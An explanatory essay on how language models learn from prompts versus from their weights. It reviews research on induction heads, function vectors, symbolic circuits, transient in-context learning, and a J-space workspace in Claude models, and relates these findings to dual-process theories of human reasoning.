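Their model also bears on the debate about whether people have one learning system or two. It was one uniform network, but it produced opposite effects on two tasks, which psychologists have often treated as a sign of two systems, because it could learn through its activity or through its weights. A single network with both ways of learning would explain why brain scans show overlapping areas active in both kinds of category task. It could also explain why people tend to try rules first, since ICL acts immediately and IWL starts only after errors. Children seem to find rule-based categories especially hard, which fits a network that needs long training before it can learn much from a prompt.

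### Words a network has never met

In Russin's experiments, the metalearned networks had already been trained on the individual features, colours and animals, and only the tasks were new. Anand and colleagues tested whether models could also handle new words. Their test for structural ICL, which uses random embeddings, is stricter than giving a chatbot an invented word like "gluck", because the software would split "gluck" into fragments that already have trained embeddings.

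Anand and colleagues first examined MultiBERT, a set of models trained to fill in missing words, with copies saved at many points in training. They took sentences of the form "the dog is happy" and replaced the noun and adjective with random embeddings. To test whether the model could still tell the noun from the adjective, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal states. The probe did well on the random embeddings early in training but later fell to chance.

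They also tested sentences like "the happy is dog", where a word's position conflicts with what the model has learned about the word. Early in training, the model's internal states represented "happy" as a noun because of its position. With more training, they increasingly represented it as an adjective, its usual part of speech. Context kept its influence for longer with rare words than with common ones, probably because training had adjusted the embeddings of common words far more often.

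The MultiBERT result is less certain than it looks because Anand and colleagues trained the probe on real words. Once the embeddings of real words contained their part of speech, the probe could use that information alone, without using what the model had inferred from the sentence. It would then fail on random words even if the model still used their position.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it looks at what a model outputs. Anand and colleagues gave Pythia-1.4B, a model that generates text, syllogisms of this form:

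```
All X are Y.
All Y are Z.
Therefore, all X are
```

They compared the probability of the right answer, Z, with that of Y. With ordinary letters, Pythia became almost perfectly accurate over training. With an untrained token in place of X, its accuracy rose early and then fell below chance, meaning that it favoured Y, perhaps because it was repeating the first premise.

To preserve structural ICL, they used active forgetting, a technique that Chen and colleagues had introduced. It resets all the embeddings to random numbers at regular intervals, here every 1,000 training steps. The network therefore can't rely on what it has memorised about a word and has to learn from the structure of the sentence. In a small network trained on an artificial grammar task, active forgetting gave near-perfect accuracy on unseen words. But it also prevented the network from memorising anything useful about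 common words.

Anand and colleagues' solution, temporary forgetting, was to reset the embeddings repeatedly during the first part of training and then let them develop normally. Common words then received many updates, and the network learned to recognise them from memory. Rare words received few updates, so their embeddings stayed close to random, and the network had already learned to handle random embeddings from context. It therefore used in-weight strategies for common words and in-context strategies for rare ones. Changing when the resets stopped shifted the balance between the two. Ordinary training on the same very uneven mix of words produced a network that handled the common words but failed on the rare ones.

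Anand and colleagues liken this division of labour to System 1 and System 2. In the network, though, the division depends on how often each word appeared in training. The network has no mechanism that detects when a habit has failed and starts a slower process.

They also adapted the method to GPT-2, an older language model. While training it further on Wikipedia sentences, they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings at each step and then restored the originals. After 2,000 steps, GPT-2's accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen X had risen from 2% to 93%, while its accuracy with ordinary letters had barely changed. The improvement is impressive because the training added no syllogisms designed to produce it. But it doesn't prove that GPT-2 learned to reason logically, because the model could get every item right by choosing the last term of the second premise.

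### Why in-context learning can fade

Singh and colleagues had earlier found that even ordinary ICL can disappear if a small network trains for long enough. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines how this happens in a two-layer transformer. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, so the network could copy that character's label. Each of the 12,800 classes also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

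To find out which strategy the network was using, they swapped the labels in the prompt. Suppose class X had always had the label 24 in training and class Y the label 25, and the prompt now paired X with 25 and Y with 24. Given another X, a network using ICL outputs 25, while one using memory outputs 24. Early in training the network mostly followed the prompt, but after about 20 million training sequences it mostly followed its memory. ICL could therefore override habit in this network, but only until the habit was well established.

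The final strategy was an unexpected mixture of the two. The network did little better than chance when the right label was missing from the prompt, but when that label was present next to the wrong character, it chose correctly between the two labels in the prompt 98.7% of the time. It used the prompt as a list of options and its memory to choose among them. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

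Both strategies use the second layer to find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output, but they differ in the first layer. During ICL, the first layer adds some information about the preceding character to each label, and the second layer finds the label whose character matches the new one. Later in training, the first layer stops attending to the preceding character, and the second layer finds the label that training has associated with the new character. Singh and colleagues took networks from different points in training and replaced the second layer of each with its final version. This hardly changed the networks' behaviour, except at the earliest stage.

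This shared layer explains why ICL appeared at all, even though a better strategy later replaced it. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on prompts where labels changed every time, so that only ICL would work. The network learned very slowly. When they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory, it learned ICL quickly. ICL was therefore easier to learn when memorising was also possible, because progress towards the memory strategy built part of what ICL needed. But if a network had already fully learned the memory strategy, ICL never appeared.

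They summarise the account in a small mathematical model, in which training reduces the quantity

$$\left(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2$$

Here *a* stands for the part that only ICL needs, *d* for the part that only the memory strategy needs, and *b* and *c* for the parts they share. Stars mark the values the network has to learn. Because the parts are multiplied (⊗), a strategy works only when all its parts are right. The last term penalises having *a* and *d* at once, so the strategies compete. The number μ makes ICL slightly less accurate in the long run, and *d* is larger than the other parts, so it takes longer to learn. In simulations, *a* grows first and then shrinks to zero as *d* takes over.

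The model predicts that ICL should last if it is as accurate as the memory strategy (μ = 0). ICL was at a disadvantage in the original task because it had to match two different drawings of the same character. Singh and colleagues therefore used the same drawing in the prompt and the query. ICL then persisted, and it showed no sign of declining in a larger 12-layer network either.

The fading of ICL differs from what happens when practice turns a rule that people follow deliberately into a habit. A practised typist can still follow an unusual instruction, but the two-layer network lost its ability to use new labels from the prompt. Long training doesn't always cause this loss, since Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had trained on far more data and could still learn from new examples. Real text may preserve ICL by constantly introducing names and facts that a model can't have memorised.

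The shared layer also makes it harder to assign ICL and IWL to separate systems. Finding the second-layer mechanism in a trained network doesn't show whether the network is learning from its prompt or choosing from memory, because that depends on what the first layer passes to the second.

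## What does a model compute when it learns from examples?

When a model answers the plum prompt directly, whatever it learns from the two demonstrations has to reach the last arrow within one forward pass. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. The largest Llama 2 model has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers. At every position, a head compares that position's contents with those of each earlier position and copies information mainly from the best matches. Researchers say the head "attends" to those positions.

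Researchers find out what an attention head does by changing its output. In an ablation, they replace the head's output with its average over many texts, which removes anything specific to the current prompt. In patching, they record the head's output on one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. If the model's answer then changes as they predicted, they have good evidence of what information the head was carrying.

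### Induction heads

The simplest mechanism completes repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the mechanism predicts B when A appears again. For example, suppose a model splits the bird name "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". After the name has appeared once, the mechanism predicts "ax" when the text reaches "w" again.

1. At the first "ax", a head in an early layer copies in information about the token just before it. The list of numbers at "ax" now records that "w" came before.
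2. At the second "w", a head in a later layer attends to the position that records "w" as its predecessor, which is "ax". This is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "ax" to the current position, which makes "ax" a likely next token. The same steps then produce "wing".

Induction heads require at least two layers because step 2 needs the result of step 1. The tokens can be anything, so a model can use induction heads to repeat a sequence that never occurred in its training data. Singh and colleagues' small network matched characters to labels in much the same way before it switched to memory.

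Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads cause in-context learning in general. The early evidence, now mainly of historical interest, came from models with one to three layers. These models developed induction heads during training just as they became better at using context, and they lost some of this ability when the researchers removed the heads.

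An induction head can't complete the plum prompt, though. The last token is an arrow, and the tokens that followed the earlier arrows were "red" and "yellow", so the head would predict one of those. Some other part of the model must represent the relation between a fruit and its colour.

### The dual-route model

Translation is also hard to explain as token-by-token copying, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy whole words. They put a word such as "waxwing" into a repeated sequence of random tokens and patched each head's output from the position just before the word appeared again. Some heads made the later token "ax" more likely, even though "w" comes first, so they were probably carrying the whole word. These concept induction heads attend to the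 end of a word, where models tend to gather its meaning, while the heads that copy single tokens attend to the next token to be copied.

Feucht and colleagues tested what each kind of head does by ablating one kind at a time in Llama 2 (7 billion weights). They gave the model a list of ten words and a parallel list to complete, such as the same words translated into English.

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
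|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Unaffected | Fails |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Unaffected |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because either route is enough. When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked for a whole sentence verbatim, the model paraphrased it, for instance changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". They compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that led one patient to read "canary" as "parrot". The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b and weaker for single-token words.

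The concept heads seem to carry meanings that aren't tied to a particular language. The researchers took the heads' output from a prompt for translating a Spanish word into Italian and patched it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then translated the Spanish word into Chinese.

The two routes run in parallel in the same forward pass and differ in what they copy, not in how much computation they do, so they don't correspond to System 1 and System 2.

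### Function vectors

In the Chinese example, the patched heads changed the word but left the instruction to answer in Chinese alone. Other heads carry the task itself. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them with a simple procedure. They first ran a model on many prompts that demonstrated one task, such as giving antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and put the averages back one head at a time. A few heads did most to restore the right answer. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector for task *t*:

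$$v_t = \sum_{\text{heads } h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of influential heads (10 in the smallest model and 100 in the largest), and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head *h* on that task.

When Todd and colleagues added this vector about a third of the way through the largest Llama 2 model, the model performed the task without any demonstrations. Its average accuracy on six tasks rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only questions that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so 83.8% is the share of that ability that the vector restored. On 34 other tasks, accuracy with the vectors was 74.2%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When a smaller model continued *The word "x" means*, it gave an antonym 55% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% of the time without it.

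The vector had little effect in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than containing the answer. A computer program can similarly refer to a function by name without containing its code. For the plum prompt, the function vector would stand for "give the colour", and later layers would supply "purple".

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. Removing induction heads had a smaller effect, and in models with more than a billion weights it did no more damage than removing random heads, if the researchers kept the top function-vector heads. Part of this result follows from how researchers identify function-vector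 heads, which is by their effect on such prompts. But Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads using 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others.

They also attribute the earlier work's different conclusion to its measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads matter more by that measure in most models. The two kinds of head are related, however. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads early in training, while none went from function-vector head to induction head.

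A function vector resembles a rule in that the model can apply it to new words, but the model may not keep it available throughout a prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that such vectors tend to work only when researchers extract them at the colon just before an answer. The researchers could not get function vectors to work at all in the Gemma 3 models.

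### The three-stage circuit

Antonyms and colours leave open how much a model relies on associations between particular words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore used rules that apply to any words at all. A prompt of this kind might read:

```
lamp ^ river ^ lamp
coin ^ tree ^ coin
shoe ^ cloud ^
```

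The rule is ABA, so the answer is "shoe". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "cloud". With randomly chosen words and two complete examples, Llama 3 (with 70 billion weights) was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues found three sets of heads that work in sequence:

1. Abstraction: in early layers, heads at the third word of each example attend to the word that it repeats. They copy that word's position in the example, and largely leave out which word it is. "Lamp" thereby gets the role A.
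2. Induction: in middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt collect the roles that completed the earlier examples and predict that A comes next. They do for roles what ordinary induction heads do for tokens.
3. Retrieval: in later layers, heads look up which word has the role A in the unfinished example and copy "shoe" to the output.

The main evidence comes from patching between prompts that use the same words in different roles. "Lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but the word is A in the first (ABA) and B in the second (ABB). When the researchers swapped the outputs of the abstraction heads at that word, the model shifted towards the other rule's answer. Since the word was the same, the heads must have been encoding its role. Ablating the most important heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas the researchers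 had to ablate almost all of the least important heads to get the same result.

The second-stage heads correlated only weakly with ordinary induction heads (0.13) but strongly with function-vector heads (0.82). Yang and colleagues conclude that the second-stage and function-vector heads are essentially the same. But they measured both kinds on the ABA and ABB prompts, so the match doesn't show that the heads that handle antonyms also manipulate abstract roles.

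The roles weren't perfectly abstract either, because the heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason about its form. They compare this effect with people's behaviour on the Wason selection task, and propose that the human brain may also process symbols only approximately.

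### Structure or shortcuts?

Older studies of whether models grasp the structure of a task relied mostly on accuracy. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels did little harm to accuracy, which suggested that models ignored the relation between inputs and labels. Wei and colleagues then found that larger models do learn from switched labels. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models were good at analogies, but Lewis and Mitchell questioned in 2024 whether this ability was robust. Accuracy can't settle such disputes when a shortcut and a rule give the same answers.

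In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. In some training sets, each token appeared only as an A or only as a B, so a network could infer ABA by recognising the third token as an A, without comparing it with the other tokens.

To find out what a network had learned, they changed its internal state at the third token by subtracting the average state for one role and adding the average for the other. If the network represents the role separately from the token, this change should make it give the answer that the opposite rule requires. They call the share of prompts on which this happens the flip rate.

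When any token could play either role, the flip rate was 98%. When every token had a fixed role, it was close to zero, although the networks still answered almost perfectly on sequences like those in training. Other kinds of variety had the same effect:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 different examples | 100% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
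| 500 or more tokens, 2 rules | Close to 100% |

Li and Webb also tested networks on sequences in which the tokens had swapped roles. Networks trained with 100 tokens in fixed roles failed, but those with much larger vocabularies succeeded even when every role had been fixed in training. Presumably it is easier to compare three tokens than to memorise the roles of thousands. Some networks with small vocabularies changed their method during training. They first solved the task without representing roles, and their flip rate rose sharply only long after they had reached high accuracy.

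More surprisingly, a plain network without attention heads also reached a flip rate of 100%, although it took about twice as many training steps to master the task. So varied data seem to matter more than network design, which fits Russin and colleagues' finding that their networks learned whichever kinds of rule their training contained.

A high flip rate is weaker evidence of symbolic reasoning than the name "symbolic mechanism" suggests. With two rules, the network only needs to represent whether the third token matches the first. The small transformers also developed only the abstraction stage of the Llama 3 circuit, and they applied the rule by a different method. Still, the experiments make it hard to maintain that networks always rely on surface associations or always infer structure, because the same network design did one or the other depending on its training data.

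### Accounts that aim to cover more tasks

Each of these circuits explains a narrow class of prompts. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer a description that applies to any prompt. In each layer, the attention heads pass their combined output to a small network, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, *W*. Let *A(x)* be the attention output for the last token *x* on its own, and *A(C, x)* the output when the context *C* comes before it. The difference between them, Δ*A*, is everything that the context contributes. Now suppose that we delete the context and change the weights by

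$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\Delta A)\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

The network's first step then gives

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(x) + W\,\Delta A = W A(C, x)$$

which is exactly what the original weights gave with the context in place. A prompt therefore has the same effect on the output as a small change to the weights, although the computer never makes that change.

This is an algebraic identity that would also hold for a prompt full of gibberish, so it can't show that the model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also show that each further token in the prompt acts like a step of gradient descent, the standard training method. But they define the error that each step reduces in terms of the change the token produces, so almost any series of changes would count as gradient descent.

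Their comparison with real training is more informative. They further trained a small transformer, which had already learned to do linear regression from its prompt, on the same examples that they gave it in context. The real weight changes from training and the implicit ones from the prompt reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the formula to other positions, later layers and a more realistic design, but they also tested it on simple regression. Nobody has shown the same resemblance to training in a large language model.

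If the formula is right, we can't classify ICL as System 2 merely because it works through the network's activity instead of its weights, since the same computation can be described either way. However, unlike the lasting change that makes a habit, the implicit weight change is different for every token the model processes and disappears with the prompt.

In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied eight ordinary language models with up to 27 billion weights. To make a task that the models could not solve from familiar categories, they took the labels from each model's own internal states. They chose one direction in the space of those states and labelled each sentence by which side of the midpoint its state fell on along that direction. The model then saw hundreds of labelled sentences and had to label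 new ones.

The models learned well when their representations of the sentences varied a lot along the direction, and poorly when they varied little, even after hundreds of examples. In the successful cases, the last layer's representations of the two classes moved apart as the models saw more examples.

Xiong and colleagues then checked which of six simple learning methods best predicted the models' answers. The best predictor was a prototype learner, which averages the members of each class and assigns a new sentence to the nearer average. Some of the other methods would have given more accurate labels from the same internal states, so the models were not making full use of the information in those states.

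Comparing a sentence with two averages doesn't require testing hypotheses or keeping track of a rule. It looks more like gradual category learning than like placing Russin's coloured animals, although it happens within a prompt. This is compatible with the three-stage circuit because the tasks differ. ABA is an explicit rule, whereas few of the directions that Xiong and colleagues used are likely to correspond to a rule anyone could state. ICL probably includes both kinds of computation.

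### How many steps fit in one pass?

None of these mechanisms can run for longer on a harder problem. Each layer works only on the output of the layer below it, so in an 80-layer model, information from the prompt passes through at most 80 layers before the first output token. If the prompt grows from ten demonstrations to a thousand, each layer has about a hundred times as many positions to process, but it processes them in parallel, so the longest chain of dependent steps is still 80 layers.

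Writing removes this limit. Suppose the same model writes 200 tokens, the last of which is its answer. Each token goes back in at the bottom layer for the next pass. The longest possible chain is then

$$80 \text{ layers} \times 200 \text{ passes} = 16{,}000 \text{ layers}$$

Later passes can read both the written tokens and the internal states from earlier positions, but an internal result from layer 60 is available only to the layers above it. To use that result in layer 1, the model has to write it out as tokens.

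Both numbers are upper limits. Many written tokens only complete a word or phrase, and a chain of thought that justifies an answer the model has already reached may add no useful steps. In a single pass, one step of reasoning may take several layers, as in the Llama 3 circuit, whose three stages run from early layers to late ones. But some long problems need little depth. Adding 100 numbers one after another takes 99 additions, but a network that adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, needs only seven rounds. So 80 layers are plenty for the two-step camera puzzle, and failure on a longer problem doesn't by itself show that the model ran out of layers.

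### Does a fixed circuit deliberate?

The best case for counting the three-stage circuit as deliberation is that it infers a rule from the prompt, keeps the rule separate from the words that illustrate it, and applies it to words that have no association with one another. These operations occur in order, and the answer depends on each. Hagendorff and colleagues assumed that nothing like this could happen in a single pass. The fixed number of layers isn't a decisive objection, because Evans and Stanovich don't define deliberate thought by its length, and a person who works out a two-step problem has still deliberated.

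But a system can follow an abstract rule without deliberating. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants can learn rules like ABA and ABB, and few people would credit infants with deliberate reasoning. Adults also apply the grammar of their own language to new sentences without effort. As far as the experiments show, the circuit could be autonomous, which is the defining feature of Type 1 processing, and run whenever a prompt contains the right pattern of repetitions. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the model can suppress the circuit, or whether the circuit relies on a memory store that other tasks can fill.

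The second case seems stronger to me than the first only on the present evidence, and it could change.

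## Can a model hold in mind and reuse what the prompt implies?

Deliberate reasoning needs a place to store a conclusion while working on the next step. The circuit that completes ABA patterns doesn't show that a model has one, because each stage may pass its result directly to the next. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a store in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. They found a small set of internal representations, the J-space, that the model is ready to put into words but often doesn't.

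They started from global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised processors working automatically and in parallel. Information becomes available for report and flexible reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processors can read. The theory is also meant to explain consciousness, but researchers can test its division between automatic and flexible processing without settling whether a model is conscious.

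### The Jacobian lens

People can usually describe what they are deliberately thinking about, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the list of numbers at layer ℓ and token position *t*. A small change to this list passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's lists at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of how much each final number changes for a small change in each earlier number. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts:

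$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a list in the middle of the network, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the list, $W_U$ gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities rank the tokens by how strongly this internal state would, on average, incline the model to say them.

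The averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. For example, if a model is prompted to write "yes" when an animal has eight legs, a representation of "spider" would make "yes" more likely. Averaged across a thousand ordinary texts, the same representation would mainly make "spider" and related words more likely.

At each layer, the lens gives every token its own direction, called a J-lens vector, in the space of internal states. The J-space consists of the states formed by adding positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers and shows the next word in the last few. In the layers between, it often picks out words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

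### Changing an unwritten step

One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". In the middle layers, the lens picked out "spider". To find out whether the answer depended on this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the network. If *V* is a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for these words, then $c = V^{\dagger}h$ gives the amount of each in the state *h* ($V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of *V*). They swapped the two amounts, an operation written σ, and put the result back:

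$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Everything in *h* outside those two directions stayed the same. The model now answered "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the unwritten step with a random alternative of the same kind. In 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the top answer changed to the one the new step implied.

The vector for "spider" might already partly encode "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17%, so the model was using the intermediate step before it had computed the answer.

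When Opus 4.5 completed the arithmetic problem "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 gave the answer 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 gave 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The answers differed because the model applied whichever operations remained to the replacement number.

These experiments found intermediate results inside a single pass, and evidence that the answer depends on them. Hagendorff and colleagues' accuracy scores couldn't show either, and their assumption that a pass can't contain such steps is wrong for these models, at least for short chains. But the experiments don't show that a model reaches every quick answer this way. In the same arithmetic problem, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model probably did the first addition outside the J-space.

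Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the network's activity. They built a representation of each intermediate step without using the lens, by averaging the model's internal states over several prompts that implied it. They then split this representation into a part inside the J-space, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-space contents fixed, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

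### One conclusion, several uses

A person who works out that a passage is about France can use that conclusion to answer many questions. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same flexibility in a model by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model gave China's capital, language and continent instead.

The results were less consistent in a wider test of 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Failures were most common where the original concept had registered only weakly in the J-space. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens misses.

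A further experiment compared flexible uses of a conclusion with a routine one. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in a language that the text never named, then swapped that language for another in the J-space. These were the results for a Spanish passage:

| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
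| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar across eight passages. The lens picked out the language about equally often in all the tasks, including continuation, where changing it made no difference. So finding a concept in the J-space doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task.

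In other cases, the information enters the J-space only when a question calls for it. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, numbers almost never appeared in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the model answered "46". Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", although the model never wrote the number itself. The swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

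This is closer to the psychological distinction than a comparison of easy and hard tasks would be, because the model uses the same information in two ways. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing in a model as processing that doesn't need the J-space, but then it would be circular to conclude that automatic tasks survive without it. The language and line-length experiments avoid this problem because there is an independent reason to call continuation a habit, namely that the model did it throughout training.

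### Supposing and suppressing

One experiment comes close to testing cognitive decoupling, the half of Evans and Stanovich's definition that concerns suppositions. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The instruction made "python" much more active in the J-space. A separate measure of the code's language, from which they had removed the J-space component, hardly changed, although it changed a great deal when the code really was in Python. The same pattern held when they asked the model to imagine a different verb tense, part of speech or capitalisation.

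The model apparently represented the supposition without overwriting its record of the facts. To show full decoupling, an experimenter would also have to check that the model can reason from the supposition and later drop it.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model could suppress an obvious response. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one, then removed the J-lens vector for the implied answer from the early part of the J-space's range of layers. The model could still name the implied country, but when asked for a different one, its failure rate rose about fivefold across 63 such items. Removing an unrelated concept of the same category had a much smaller effect.

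This bears on whether a model can override a default. The model apparently needs an early representation of France to avoid outputting "France", but not to output it. However, the default here came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the J-space also helps demonstrations override a habit from training, as when a prompt pairs red fruits with "blue".

### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next disabled most of the J-space at once by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking its answer. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero when the band was wide, while most predictions in ordinary text changed much less.

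They then ran fourteen tasks on Sonnet 4.5:

| Effect of the widest removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd-one-out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Performance well below that of the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5 | Completing analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, multi-step questions, trivia, translation, summarising, writing sonnets |
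| Depended on written reasoning | School mathematics problems, which held up much better with a chain of thought than with direct answers |

The mathematics result supports the notepad account of written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that once the model has written down an intermediate result, it no longer has to keep it in the J-space.

The other results fit a division between deliberate and automatic tasks less well. Translation between familiar languages is a well-practised skill, but performance on it fell. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, but trivia scores fell sharply.

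The tasks also differ in the kind of answer they required. In the five where performance held up, the model could choose from a few options or copy from the text, whereas in the seven where performance dropped, it had to produce its own answer. The J-space may therefore matter for producing content as well as for reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model also has to produce a chain of thought, and mathematics with a chain of thought was fairly robust.

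### How much can it hold?

Working memory is the other half of Evans and Stanovich's definition, so the size of the J-space also matters. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position. Together, these vectors account for less than 10% of the variance in the model's internal states.

Several vectors can represent one idea, so 25 vectors are not necessarily 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of their names became active within the first few items, including those it had not yet read, probably because it was representing the category. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were active at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the colours replaced the animals within a few words.

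Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare this with the three or four items that most estimates allow human working memory. Both neuroscientists helped develop global workspace theory, and they wrote their commentary in discussion with the Anthropic team. The J-space plays a role in flexible tasks but not routine ones, which they find very similar to the division of labour in people. In their first draft, they asked for better evidence of competition, and Gurnee and colleagues then added new analyses.

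In one of these, the model had to copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. Two simple concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared together in the J-space about as often as chance predicted, but a concept and an arithmetic problem rarely did. At positions where one was active, the other was active 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. The answer to the problem reached the top of the lens's ranking in 95% of trials when the model had only the problem to work on, and in 72% when it also had to concentrate on a concept.

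Dehaene and Naccache consider this a sign of limited capacity but are unsure how closely the limits resemble human ones. The drop is modest, and it concerns whether the answer became active, not whether the model could have reported it.

A transformer also differs in structure from human working memory. A person who loses an item from working memory may not get it back, but a transformer's attention heads can retrieve what the model computed at earlier positions. Each position can store only a little, but the whole prompt remains available. Dehaene and Naccache add that the brain keeps its workspace active through loops between regions. A forward pass has no loops, but successive layers can partly serve the same function, as can successive tokens when the model writes.

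### From facts to learned rules

In most of these experiments, the model used the prompt to retrieve and combine facts it had learned in training, such as that spiders have eight legs and that Victor Hugo wrote in French. In-context learning can also require a model to infer a new rule and apply it. Whether such a rule enters the J-space is a separate question.

There are some reasons to suspect that it does. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the J-space badly impaired analogy completion, which resembles inferring a task from demonstrations. They also point out that earlier researchers could translate function vectors into words, and that the heads carrying these vectors lie at similar depths to the heads that spread J-space contents between positions. In another experiment, a prompt described earlier choices between A and B and how the last one had turned out. Words for repeating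 or switching became active in the J-space, depending on which strategy the outcome favoured. Swapping these words reversed the model's next choice.

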